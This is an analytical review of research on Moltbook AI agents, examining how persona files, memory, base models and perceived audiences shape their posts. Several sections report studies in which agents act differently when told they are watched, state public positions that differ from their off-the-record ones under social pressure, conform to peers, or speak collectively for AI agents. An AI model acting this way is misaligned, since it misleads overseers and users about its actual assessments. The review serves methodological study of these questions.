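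On 25 February, the platform introduced a puzzle that made posting harder and loosened its rules on following. Posts more than doubled, the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, and crypto's share of the general submolt rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. The puzzle is unlikely to have caused the increase in posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect the looser following rules and an influx of new agents, but their data can't separate the two. They attribute the fall in posting in March to one new line in the instructions, which told agents not to post merely because time had passed. However, posting fell from the level of the February surge and stayed above the 12,176 posts a day recorded before it, so some of the drop may simply have been the surge ending.

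Zerhoudi and colleagues also sort behaviours by whether they changed. They call posting volume and upvoting instruction-driven, and they attribute to the model whatever stayed the same through all six changes, including a flattering tone and similar self-descriptions. This doesn't follow, because none of the changes was about tone or self-description. A line that stayed in skill.md throughout, or in OpenClaw's default persona file, could also have kept these behaviours constant. Even an example can influence agents without telling them what to do. Every example of a post in the 41 archived files uses the general submolt, which may help explain why that submolt still has about 38% of the remaining posts when its minting posts are excluded. A researcher could test this by naming a different submolt in the example and seeing whether posts move there.

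### Tracing common themes to the agent's files

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* tries to explain what agents post by how OpenClaw assembles the model's input. The researchers inspected the files of one agent, Corvus, and counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Before Corvus read anything on Moltbook, its input contained about 25,300 tokens of fixed material. A 200-token post by another agent made up less than 0.8% of the total.

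The paper describes four ways this input shapes posts. Files about the agent's identity and work lead it to write about itself. The agent does not automatically save posts by others, so they stay in the input only briefly and conversations remain shallow. Statements about the agent's impermanence lead the model to reason about mortality and dependence, as people do in its training data. Finally, weaker cues bring up knowledge from training, as when an agent compared checking software to authenticating hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad.

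The default files are most convincing as an explanation for posts about memory. OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md tells every agent that it wakes up fresh each session and that its files are its continuity. The default SOUL.md makes nearly the same point. In *When Agents Talk*, memory was the largest of 98 topics among posts with more than 50 comments, accounting for 294 of 4,943 posts. One agent complained that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". The files supplied the fact about sessions, but the model added the begging, unless this agent had a more dramatic persona file than the default.

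This makes the default files a plausible source of the theme, but the paper did not test whether changing a file would change the posts. It inspected only one agent, and a component's size is a poor guide to its influence. Corvus's SOUL.md and identity file together came to about 710 tokens, less than 3% of the fixed material, yet the paper describes them as very influential. A 200-token post could likewise have a large effect on an agent's reply to it.

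The measure of self-reference is also unreliable. The paper reports that topics about AI agents themselves made up 10.4% of all topics but 21.3% of posts. Human coders agreed with the automated classification of whom or what a post is about in only 35.3% of cases, with a κ of 0.09, barely better than chance. The framework can also fit almost any post, because its fourth mechanism covers posts with no identifiable source in the files.

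The researchers propose a proper test: shortening SOUL.md or rotating its content to see whether agents write less about themselves. For the memory theme, I would make a more specific change and replace the line about waking up fresh with "Notes from earlier sessions are in the memory folder". The replacement has to go into both SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, or the model will still get the original idea from the other file. If agents still write posts mourning their lost memories, the theme probably has another source, such as the base model's training.

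Statements of collective identity are harder to explain this way. The default files encourage an agent to see itself as someone with opinions, but the versions that Wilson and colleagues reproduce contain nothing about loyalty to other agents. The collective language would have to come from a custom persona file, the feed or the base model.

### Why a public profile does not predict behaviour

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.9% of agents never posted in a submolt matching the topic of their public profile. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Columbia finding that persona files had obvious effects, because the Columbia study examined private persona files rather than public profiles. An agent called "your friendly AI helper" in public could have detailed private instructions to argue about Stoicism.

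The choice of submolt is also a weak test of whether an agent behaves as its profile describes. Most posts go to the general submolt, and 83.9% of the agents linked to an owner's X account were active in only one submolt. An agent that describes itself as a chess enthusiast and writes only about chess will count as a mismatch if it posts everything in the general submolt. It would count as a match if it posted in the chess submolt instead, even though Zerhoudi and colleagues found that submolt full of other subjects.

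The team also compared the words in profiles and posts and found an average overlap of 2.3%. Its measure divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. If a profile has six distinct words and the agent's posts contain 600, including all six, the overlap is only 1%. Agents with short profiles and many posts will therefore almost always score low.

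Researchers would need to obtain the private persona files from operators to learn how closely agents follow their personas. Because of the mismatch between profiles and persona files, filtering a crawl to exclude agents whose profiles mention AI rights will miss those that mention them only in their persona files.

### Fresh, accumulated and exchanged memories

Memory is the hardest of these components to ablate because the agent helps to write it. A researcher can compare three conditions while keeping the persona, base model and feed the same. In the fresh condition, the agent starts with no notes or earlier conversation. In the accumulated condition, it starts with a copy of its own history, perhaps saved after a month on Moltbook. In the exchanged condition, it starts with another agent's history.

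The difference between the accumulated and fresh conditions shows what the agent's history adds. The exchanged condition helps show whether that effect depends on the particular history. If an agent begins to write "we agents" only after receiving notes from an agent that already did, those notes are the likely source.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) tried such exchanges in a simulated world. The researchers added a strongly authoritarian agent as the 51st inhabitant and swapped its memories with those of ordinary agents in 20 pairings. Persona and memory evidently both mattered, because ordinary agents with the authoritarian's memories and agents with the authoritarian persona and an ordinary agent's memories all behaved in ways that fell between the two originals.

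The effects of the persona file and memory are not fully separable, because the authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian memories. Exchanging the memories therefore also passes on some of that persona's opinions and style. Reducing the notes to plain facts before the exchange could help. For example, "Put three disobedient agents in their place" would become "Argued with three agents about moderation". Comparing results from the plain and original notes would show how much of the effect comes from the way the persona recorded events.

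Researchers can also easily delete too little. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw runs heartbeat tasks in the agent's main session. A session keeps its own history apart from the memory files. In the Columbia experiment, each agent had one continuing session across its scheduled visits. Unless the researchers' wipe also cleared that session, Drifter and Ghost could still have had earlier visits in their input. Their rules also prohibited recalling previous interactions, so the experiment may partly have tested whether agents can act as if they had no memory.

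OpenClaw loads an agent's long-term memory file only in the main session, so a researcher who uses a separate session may unintentionally test the agent without that memory.

In long experiments, a session's history may approach the model's context limit. OpenClaw then replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that compressed text may omit important constraints and that earlier instructions may lose priority. For example, an operator might tell an agent in chat to stay out of arguments about AI rights. If the summary omits this instruction, the agent may join such arguments a week later, and its new posts will look like a change of inclination or an effect of the feed. The persona file doesn't have this problem because OpenClaw reinserts it from the original.

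Summaries can also bias a comparison between agents. An agent fills its session sooner if it writes long posts or if its model has a smaller token limit. In the Columbia experiment, the limits ranged from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens. The component under test can therefore affect how often an agent loses detail from its past. Wilson and colleagues logged these events, but adjusting for them statistically could remove part of the effect a researcher wants to measure.

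Short runs avoid this if they all end before the first summary. For longer runs, researchers can check OpenClaw's session records. These include a count of completed summaries and the time the agent last saved its memory before a summary, according to *session management compaction*, a copy of the software's documentation. Researchers can then exclude runs with different numbers of summaries, but this discards data selectively if one condition fills its sessions faster. It is better to create one summary in advance and start every run from it. Repeating the test with several summaries of the same history would then show whether the result depends on what one of them left out.

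## Comparing agents that run on different base models

Testing the fourth premise, that a tendency belongs to the base model, requires changing the model and keeping the agent's files, the reverse of the ablations in the last section. If agents with the same persona, instructions and feed write "we agents" more often on one model than on another, the model contributes to the tendency. If the rates are equal, the model may still contribute, because both models could have learned the same habit.

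### Why a crawl can't support the comparison

A Moltbook crawl seldom reveals which base model an agent runs on. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, one agent may also run on several models. An operator might use a cheap model for routine comments and an expensive one for long posts, so an account's model label could be wrong for a particular post.

Agents' reports of their own base model can also be wrong. In *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract hidden instructions from models, 11 of 41 models claimed to come from the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, for example by hiding the question in a story. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. Plain questions seem to work better, at least for some models.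 *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. A straightforward introduction post is therefore better evidence of an agent's base model than a remark made in character.

An agent's name can also suggest the wrong base model. In the Columbia experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the agent running GPT 5.4 posted as "gpt4oclaw", so a keyword search would assign it to the much older GPT-4o.

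Even with perfect labels, there would be a second problem, because operators choose the model and the persona together. Suppose that 80 of 100 agents on model A are philosophers and 20 are coders, while on model B the numbers are reversed. Philosophers make collective-identity statements in 10% of posts and coders in 2%, whichever model they use. Model A's agents then average 8.4% and model B's 3.6%. Model A's agents speak for AI agents more than twice as often, although the model has no effect. Comparing philosophers only with philosophers would fix this, but outsiders can't see the persona files.

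### Identifying a model from its style

Researchers could try to recover the missing base-model labels from the posts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked five models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of candidates. The three best detectors named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

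The three detectors did much worse on the other eight developers, where the best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, was right 35% of the time. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. All three detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

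A "Claude" label on Moltbook posts could therefore cover several models. If Claude wrote 300 posts in a sample and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wrote 100, a detector with these error rates would label about 383 posts as Claude, and 23% of those labels would be wrong. The error rate on real posts could be higher, since many are short and a persona file may have changed their style.

Inferring an agent's model from its posts can also make comparisons circular. If a detector uses musings about memory as a sign of Claude, researchers who use its labels will find that Claude muses about memory. An account can also be recognisable without revealing its model. A classifier in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) identified the author of a text with 89.6% accuracy on Moltbook, compared with 45.8% on Reddit. Many of the Moltbook accounts must share a model, so the classifier presumably also relied on personas,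 topics or templates.

### Rotating models across personas

Assigning base models to agents is easier than guessing which models they run on. Roytburg and Ippolito did this in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (October 2026), which used five open-weight models of roughly similar size in 214 simulated social networks: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, Gemma-4-31B and Magistral-Small.

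The personas came from real Moltbook accounts. Each agent's prompt contained an account's name, its profile description and up to five of its old posts, but not the name of the base model. Every agent first wrote one post. Over the next 100 steps, each agent had a 30% chance per step of becoming active. An active agent saw a feed of 20 posts and could read a thread, comment or write a post. The feed favoured recent and much-discussed posts, with some randomness so that agents did not all see the same ones. If the agents on one model exceeded their fair share of posts by more than five percentage points, the simulator temporarily stopped them from posting.

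To separate the effect of the model from that of the persona, Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the models among the personas. In a network of 20 agents, gpt-oss might power personas 1 to 10 and Magistral personas 11 to 20. In another run with the same personas, the two models swap. A popular persona then helps both models equally, and any difference in the average comes from the models. The researchers ran 100 networks with two models, 90 with three (30 agents per network) and 24 with four (40 agents per network).

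The main outcome was the number of comments an agent received from others. On average, the same persona received 11.5 comments per post with gpt-oss as its base model and 8.9 with Magistral.

### Measuring excess engagement

To see which models' agents commented on which others, Roytburg and Ippolito compared the observed comments with what random choice would produce:

H = observed share / expected share − 1

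The observed share is the fraction of comments in the run that agents on model X make on posts by agents on model Y, excluding comments on an agent's own posts. The expected share is what that fraction would be if agents commented equally often and chose authors at random.

With ten Magistral agents and ten gpt-oss agents, a random comment has a 10/20 chance of coming from a Magistral agent and then a 10/19 chance of going to a gpt-oss agent, because the commenter can't choose itself. The expected share of comments from Magistral to gpt-oss is therefore 10/20 × 10/19 ≈ 26.3%. If 184 of 500 comments go from Magistral to gpt-oss, the observed share is 36.8%. Then H = 36.8 / 26.3 − 1 ≈ +0.40, which means Magistral agents comment on gpt-oss posts 40% more than expected.

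A single value of H can be misleading, because it also rises when a model comments a lot in general. If Magistral's agents wrote 60% of all comments but chose authors at random, H towards gpt-oss would still be +0.20. Averaging H over all the commenting models largely removes this problem.

That average was +0.39 for gpt-oss in the two- and three-model networks, and agents on all five models favoured its posts. It was the most commented-on model in 94% of the runs that included it. Magistral was the only model with a negative average.

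These results depend partly on the simulator's rules. In a test with one set of personas and no limit on posting, GLM-4 wrote 74–83% of all posts. In a three-model network, the average H towards gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52. Moltbook doesn't limit posts by base model, so the most popular model there could simply be the one that posts the most.

### How much the model and the persona explain

Roytburg and Ippolito also calculated how much of the variation in comments per post they could explain from each factor:

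| Models in the network | Persona | Agent's own model | Own model and the others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8.6% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| Three | 7.0% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| Four | 5.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

The model's share tripled as the network grew more mixed, while the persona's share declined. The pattern also held for predictions about agents left out of the calculation. In the four-model networks, the model still explained 32% of the variation, while predictions from the persona were worse than guessing the average.

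An agent's success depends on which other models are present, for example because some comment more than others. When the calculation includes these other models, as in the last column, the choice of models explains almost as much of the variation in success in two-model networks as in four-model ones. The mix of models did not vary among the four-model networks, which all contained the same four.

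The runs also differed in more than the number of models. All 24 four-model runs included gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular models, and none included Gemma. These runs used only two random draws of personas. In 39 further four-model runs that did include Gemma, it came last in 30, although it had been in the middle group in the smaller networks. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which models it competes with.

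Models seem to have attracted comments through what they wrote. Once the researchers knew the length and style of an agent's posts, also knowing its model barely improved their predictions of comments. Posts by gpt-oss were long, and in the four-model networks, adjusting for length roughly halved its lead in comments.

### Recovering the model from word use

The simulation produced 145,090 posts and comments, each with a known model and persona. Roytburg and Ippolito trained a simple classifier on words, word pairs and short strings of characters. From a single text, it identified the model with 92% accuracy and the persona with 33%. For personas absent from its training data, it still identified the model 90% of the time. A base model therefore leaves traces in the text that persist when the persona changes, as a stable disposition must.

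The gap between 92% accuracy for models and 33% for personas understates the effect of personas. The classifier had to choose among five models but 43 personas, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time for models and 2.3% for personas. A single comment may also contain little of a persona's subject matter. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in all of an agent's posts identified the model 80% of the time and the persona 73% of the time.

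A method designed to capture only style identified the base model 76% of the time but the persona only 22%. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model shows mainly in style and the persona mainly in topic. The separation isn't complete, because a model's typical phrases can also reflect topic. GLM-4's included "resonates deeply", which is a matter of style, but gpt-oss's included "merkle root" and "audit trail".

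The personas may also have influenced the agents' style, because the prompts included old Moltbook posts written by other, unknown base models. An agent that imitated these posts was imitating both the character and the model that wrote them.

### The Columbia comparison

Wilson and colleagues compared models on Moltbook itself, as part of their week-long experiment with OpenClaw agents. Four agents had the same default files but ran on different models. The control agent, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as a fifth:

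| Model | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 215.9 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190.9 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 95.6 | 0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144.5 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (control) | 91.9 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |

The Gemini row isn't a fair comparison, because the control received a different trigger prompt, which kept reminding it to follow its persona file. Gemini's higher rate of questions could come from the model or from those reminders.

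The four agents in the experiment with modified operating rules also ran on Gemini, but without reminders of the persona. All four asked more questions and disagreed less than any agent on another model. This suggests that Gemini accounts for some of the difference, though the modified rules could also have contributed.

The Opus, Sonnet, GPT and Qwen agents received identical prompts, so their results are easier to compare. The two Claude agents, Opus and Sonnet, wrote much more than the GPT agent. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that Claude models may be more argumentative by default, but Opus and GPT differed by less than one percentage point on disagreement. With one agent per model, a few lively threads could produce a gap of that size.

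The paper calls submolt use the "starkest divergence" between models but later concludes that the choice of model had surprisingly little effect on it. The numbers fit the first statement better, since two agents never left the general submolt while the Qwen agent visited six.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wilson and colleagues call the persona file the dominant influence, while Roytburg and Ippolito find that the base model matters more. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Wilson and colleagues measured what agents wrote, such as the length of their posts. The main figures from Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation describe the comments an agent received, which also depend on what the other agents tend to respond to.

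The personas also differed. The Columbia team's persona files included some instructions on how to write, whereas the simulated agents had only a short biography and some old posts to imitate. If Roytburg and Ippolito had included a character as terse as Oracle, the persona would probably have explained more of the variation.

The two studies also used entirely different models. Two small open-weight models may follow a persona less closely than Claude Opus does, or differ more from each other in style. Neither study can settle this. The Columbia study never ran the same custom persona on two models, so it can't show whether Contrarian would have been equally argumentative on Claude.

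### Style, stance and the missing experiment

Neither study measured collective-identity statements. Their evidence of differences between models mostly concerns how agents write, while collective identity concerns the positions they take. GLM-4 could write "this resonates deeply" in reply to a call for agents to unite or a call for them to obey their operators. A reader who recognised GLM-4's style in both replies still wouldn't know which call it was more likely to support.

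Topic isn't stance either. An agent may write about AI rights every day in order to argue against them.

To compare stance, a researcher would need to run each model with the same set of persona files, including some that don't mention AI. Every agent should get the same trigger prompt, platform instructions, memory and saved feed, and the same indication of who is reading. The researcher should take the exact model version from the software's settings rather than from the agent. The researcher should also count runs in which the agent doesn't post. Otherwise, a model that rarely posts but always writes about agents' interests when it does will look more inclined to write about them than it is.

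The people or models that code the posts shouldn't know which model wrote each one. Since style can reveal this, another model could first rewrite all the posts in the same plain style. A person would have to check a sample, because rewriting may soften a strong claim.

Suppose the results are as follows, where the percentages are shares of runs with a collective-identity statement:

| | Persona: defender of AI rights | Persona: gardener |
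|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 6% |
| Model B | 15% | 1% |
| Model C | 20% | 1% |

Model A makes the statements five percentage points more often than model B with either persona, which suggests that the tendency comes from the model. Models A and C look identical if the researcher tests only the defender persona. Testing the gardener persona too shows that model C speaks for AI agents mainly when its persona file encourages it, while model A sometimes does so without that encouragement.

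Detecting the difference between 6% and 1% with 80% probability would take roughly 200 independent runs for each model. A week of posts by one agent per model isn't enough, because each agent's posts all come from a single history.

### What it means when models agree

If agents on Claude, GPT and Qwen all write "we agents", the models may not have arrived at that attitude independently. Their agreement therefore does not by itself show that AI systems in general are inclined to side with one another.

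*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes sharing whole phrases. It can't identify the cause, but suggests shared data or training on AI-written text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text and similar training objectives and alignment methods. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. The original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to different prompts, but a better baseline would be answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The objection also applies to Moltbook, where agents on different models receive the same instructions and often the same default persona file.

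Agents on different models could also sound equally loyal to their groups because they had read the same loyal posts in their feed. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them divide points. On all 15 OpenAI models in one test, favouritism nearly vanished when agents saw their own group treat everyone equally, and reversed when they saw it favour the other group.

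Agents that run on different base models could agree without sharing a feed because their models were trained on some of the same human writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". In 52 models, the "We are" sentences were more often positive. Across all models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and in human text from the web they were 68% higher. For 44 models, this bias was statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

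Hu and colleagues then trained some of the models further on partisan tweets, which raised the advantage of "We are" in those models from 86% to 361%. When they trained one model on tweets without positive "we" sentences or negative "they" sentences, its bias fell to about its original level or lower. Models can evidently learn to speak warmly of "us" from people writing about their own groups, not about AI.

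Stories about AI can influence models too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. On questions related to the added documents, models chose misaligned actions 45% of the time without those documents, 51% with more stories of bad behaviour and 9% with more stories of good behaviour. The experiment didn't test loyalty to other agents, but it makes imitation a credible explanation. Different models may write similar manifestos on Moltbook because they were trained on the same novels about robot uprisings.

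A tendency learned from stories can still be a stable disposition. If a model speaks up for AI agents under many personas and on many feeds, it doesn't matter to the operator that the habit came from fiction. But shared training data is a reason not to count each model as independent support for a claim about AI systems in general. The formula for effective sample size gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between models, 12 models provide about as much information as two independent ones (12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8). Claude and Kimi K3 might together provide little more information than one model, if Kimi learned from Claude's outputs.

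One way to test whether an effect comes from general group language is to change the group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions together with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label. This rose to 17.4% when labels identified both the model and the others as AI assistants, and to 16.4% when the labels only put them in the same colour group. With human participants it was 11.8%, not significantly different from the unlabelled case. Much of the apparent trust in fellow AIs may therefore be a response to any shared label. Averaged over the types of group, the effect of a shared label was no longer significant when the models reasoned before answering.

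The same substitution would work for posts. A researcher could replace AI agents with translators throughout the persona file and the feed, then count how often the model writes "we translators". If it does so as often as it wrote "we agents", the model probably tends to write as a member of whatever group its context assigns it.

*The Moltbook Files* warns that Moltbook posts could enter the training data of later models and pass on traits, which could make different models agree. A comparison should therefore include models whose training data ended before January 2026. If these models make collective-identity statements as often as newer ones, the habit doesn't depend on training on Moltbook posts, although they could still have learned it from older fiction or from Chirper.ai.

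## Varying whether agents believe that humans are watching

A tendency that belongs to the base model may still depend on who seems to be reading. The fifth premise of the naive inference is that the tendency would appear even if no humans were watching. A crawl of Moltbook can't test this, because people can read every thread in it. Researchers have instead run experiments that vary what a model's input indicates about its audience. None of them counted collective-identity statements, and some varied the audience of other agents rather than humans.

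### Five descriptions of who is watching

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo varied human observation directly in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, published in May 2026. They staged 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness, each with ten rounds and four agents, all running on GPT-5.2. The agents' standing instructions differed only in a "critical notice" about observation. They used each version of the notice in 20 debates.

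The main outcome was word variety, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. A text with 120 distinct words out of 200 scores 0.6. The researchers calculated how much this ratio changed between the first and last rounds, and also measured message length.

| Notice to the agents | Rise in word variety | Standard deviation | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers observe, record and evaluate you | 24.9% | 5.4 | 1,205 |
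| You are observed, recorded and evaluated (no university named) | 24.2% | 7.9 | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor observes and evaluates you, and no humans do | 22.2% | 9.3 | 1,201 |
| No researchers observe you, and you are isolated | 20.6% | 7.7 | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but do not monitor you | 17.7% | 8.0 | 1,239 |

The notices had a statistically significant effect on word variety overall (F(4, 94) = 2.79, p = 0.031) and a much clearer effect on length (F(4, 95) = 19.55, p < 0.001). But after correction for multiple comparisons, word variety differed significantly only between the conditions describing evaluation by researchers and a passive audience of researchers (p = 0.034).

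The comparison closest to the fifth premise, between evaluation by researchers and isolation, shows a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 4.9 points if we pool the spread across all five conditions, so the data are compatible with no effect. The effect on message length is more certain but small. Agents with a passive audience wrote messages about 3% longer than the others, which was easy to detect because average length hardly varied between debates.

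Moltbook's human visitors are more like the passive audience than the evaluators, since they may read but don't grade anyone. Under the passive-audience notice, word variety rose even less than in isolation. A researcher who used the evaluation condition to represent "humans are watching" would estimate an audience effect of +4.3 points, while one who used the passive-audience condition would estimate −2.9.

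### What the debates can support

Word variety is a weak measure for this purpose because it doesn't capture what an agent argues. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that agents defended much the same positions under every notice, and an automated score for emotional tone showed no significant difference (p = 0.335). The visible differences were in presentation. Agents under evaluation used more numbered lists and bold headings, while isolated agents wrote more continuous prose.

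The ratio also depends on length, because common words recur in long texts. A debate whose messages become shorter will therefore seem to gain variety. One quoted round 7 message from an isolated agent has only 431 characters, about a third of that condition's average. Comparing samples of equal length would avoid this problem.

Besides changing the observer, the evaluation notices told agents that someone was assessing their ethical alignment and how they represented their own nature. The agents may have responded to these criteria rather than to being watched. This is more likely because they were debating AI consciousness, and so discussing themselves. The result would need to be tested with other topics and models before it could count as a general tendency of language models.

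The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of its fifth condition, "paraphrase_implicit". The theory section describes it as the unmonitored setting in different words. The methods section describes it as strict monitoring by an AI auditor, and the paper relies on this version to claim that human observers affect agents more than machine observers do. If the first account is correct, the experiment contains no evidence about machine observers. The full prompts, which the paper says are in a supplement, should show which account is right. In either case, word variety in this condition did not differ significantly from that in any other.

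Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that two independent runs of the other four conditions produced almost identical averages. In three conditions the averages matched to one decimal place (isolation was 20.4% both times). They present this as proof of reliability, but with 20 debates per condition and this much variation between debates, averages from independent runs would typically differ by one or two percentage points. They don't explain the match, so a replication by another team would be better evidence of reliability than the reported one.

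### Public and off-the-record answers

A larger experiment found much bigger differences, but it hid the agents' answers from another agent rather than from humans. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss a decision for five rounds. The agents played members of a promotion committee, environmental organisations considering a climate bill, or coauthors deciding whether to submit a manuscript. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

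At each turn, an agent first gave off-the-record answers, which the prompt described as confidential and hidden from the other participant. It then gave public answers. Only its public statement entered the shared conversation. Each statement began with a choice between two positions, such as "endorse" or "do not endorse", so the researchers could count how often an agent's public and off-the-record choices differed.

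The experiment varied the social stakes for one of the agents. In some runs, a past favour or a future decision about tenure, promotion or funding made it useful for that agent to agree with the other. In other runs, the added background supported the agent's own position, or no background was added. Each of ten models was run five times on every combination of three scenarios and five backgrounds, for a total of 750 runs.

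The targeted agent's public and off-the-record positions differed in 2.8% of turns without added background and in 39.9% when agreement was socially useful. The figure was 0.5% when the background supported the agent's own position, so extra text alone did not produce the gap. For the other agent, the gap remained below 1% when agreement was useful to its partner.

The average conceals a wide spread between models:

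| Model | Positions differ, past reason to agree | Positions differ, future reason to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% |

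Each percentage comes from 75 turns in only 15 conversations, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. The scenarios also matter. When there was a future reason to agree, four models publicly agreed in exactly a third of turns, as they would if they always agreed in one scenario and never in the other two.

A low score doesn't mean that a model resisted the pressure. When it had a future reason to agree, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the other agent's side 33.3% of the time, both in public and off the record. Its public and off-the-record statements never differed, although the social stakes had presumably changed both. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed more often off the record (26.7%) than in public (10.7%), a reversal that a researcher who looked only at the size of the gap would miss.

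The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Agents chose a position and also answered 15 survey questions on a five-point scale. When agreement was useful, public and off-the-record scores fell on opposite sides of neutral in 6.6% of pairs, up from 2.6%. Forcing a choice between two positions can turn a small change of emphasis into a reversal.

### Why an off-the-record answer is not a truer one

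Some off-the-record statements read like confessions. One agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour its sponsor's influence, while still considering the evidence for promotion insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the public and off-the-record answers as outputs under different descriptions of the audience. They explicitly reject the idea that the off-the-record answer shows what the model really thought, and they don't treat the public answer as a reading of its beliefs either.

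The prompts give another reason for caution. In two of the three scenarios, the targeted agent's role description states which way it would lean if it judged the case purely on its merits. In one version of the climate scenario, the agent also reads that its organisation once "privately had reservations" about a strategy that it supported in public. An agent that endorses the bill publicly and objects off the record may be continuing the story in its prompt. The researchers did not tell agents to behave this way, and the role description alone produced almost no gap. But the combination of an inclination and a powerful colleague suggests a familiar plot in which someone supports in public what they oppose in private.

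The confidential answers also had an implied reader, since somebody had asked for them. The prompt promised that the other participant wouldn't see them, but not that no human would. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to being seen by an influential counterpart, in this case another agent playing a human professional. On Moltbook, the nearest equivalent is an agent that agrees with a popular agent in a thread and disagrees elsewhere. That would be a performance for other agents.

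*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' private answers can be more distorted than their public ones. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, each of the other agents gave a private answer that its peers couldn't see. With three agents pushing the falsehood, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Without any such agents, only 0.6% ended the discussion with the false answer.

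Part of this gap arises because the private question required an answer, whereas an agent in the chat could talk about something else. Agents ignored the claim in 36.6% of the turns in which their private answer was false. But in another 28.6% of those turns, they addressed the claim in the chat and hedged or rejected it. The private answers reflect the discussion's effect on the agents, so they don't show what the agents would have answered without it. A researcher therefore can't assume that public posts exaggerate a tendency and that private answers reveal its natural level.

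### Being visible and being evaluated

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a simpler manipulation. A model joins 19 other people in a meeting to decide whether to display an apple or a banana. It has a stated preference for one fruit, hears from several people who prefer the other, and then votes. The prompt describes the ballot either as named and visible to everyone or as anonymous. Neither fruit is the correct answer, so the model has little reason to treat the others' preferences as evidence about which one is right.

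Four of the six models voted with the others more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to visibility, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. This fits Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's distinction between an audience and an evaluator. If a study changes both at once, we can't tell which one the agent responded to.

This manipulation is useful for the question about Moltbook because the watchers are people and both versions of the prompt mention who can see the vote. But these people are fellow members of a group with known preferences. Strangers reading a forum put less clear pressure on an agent, which may not know what they would like to read.

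### Telling an agent that nobody is watching

An unwatched condition is harder to create than a watched one because telling an agent "you are not being observed" raises the subject of observation. An agent that would otherwise have written about memory may then write about surveillance. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that GPT-5.2 responded to the meaning of their isolation notice and not just its vocabulary, because the notice negated the same words that the evaluation notice used. That would ease the concern, but the evidence for it is the 4.3-point difference, which was not statistically significant.

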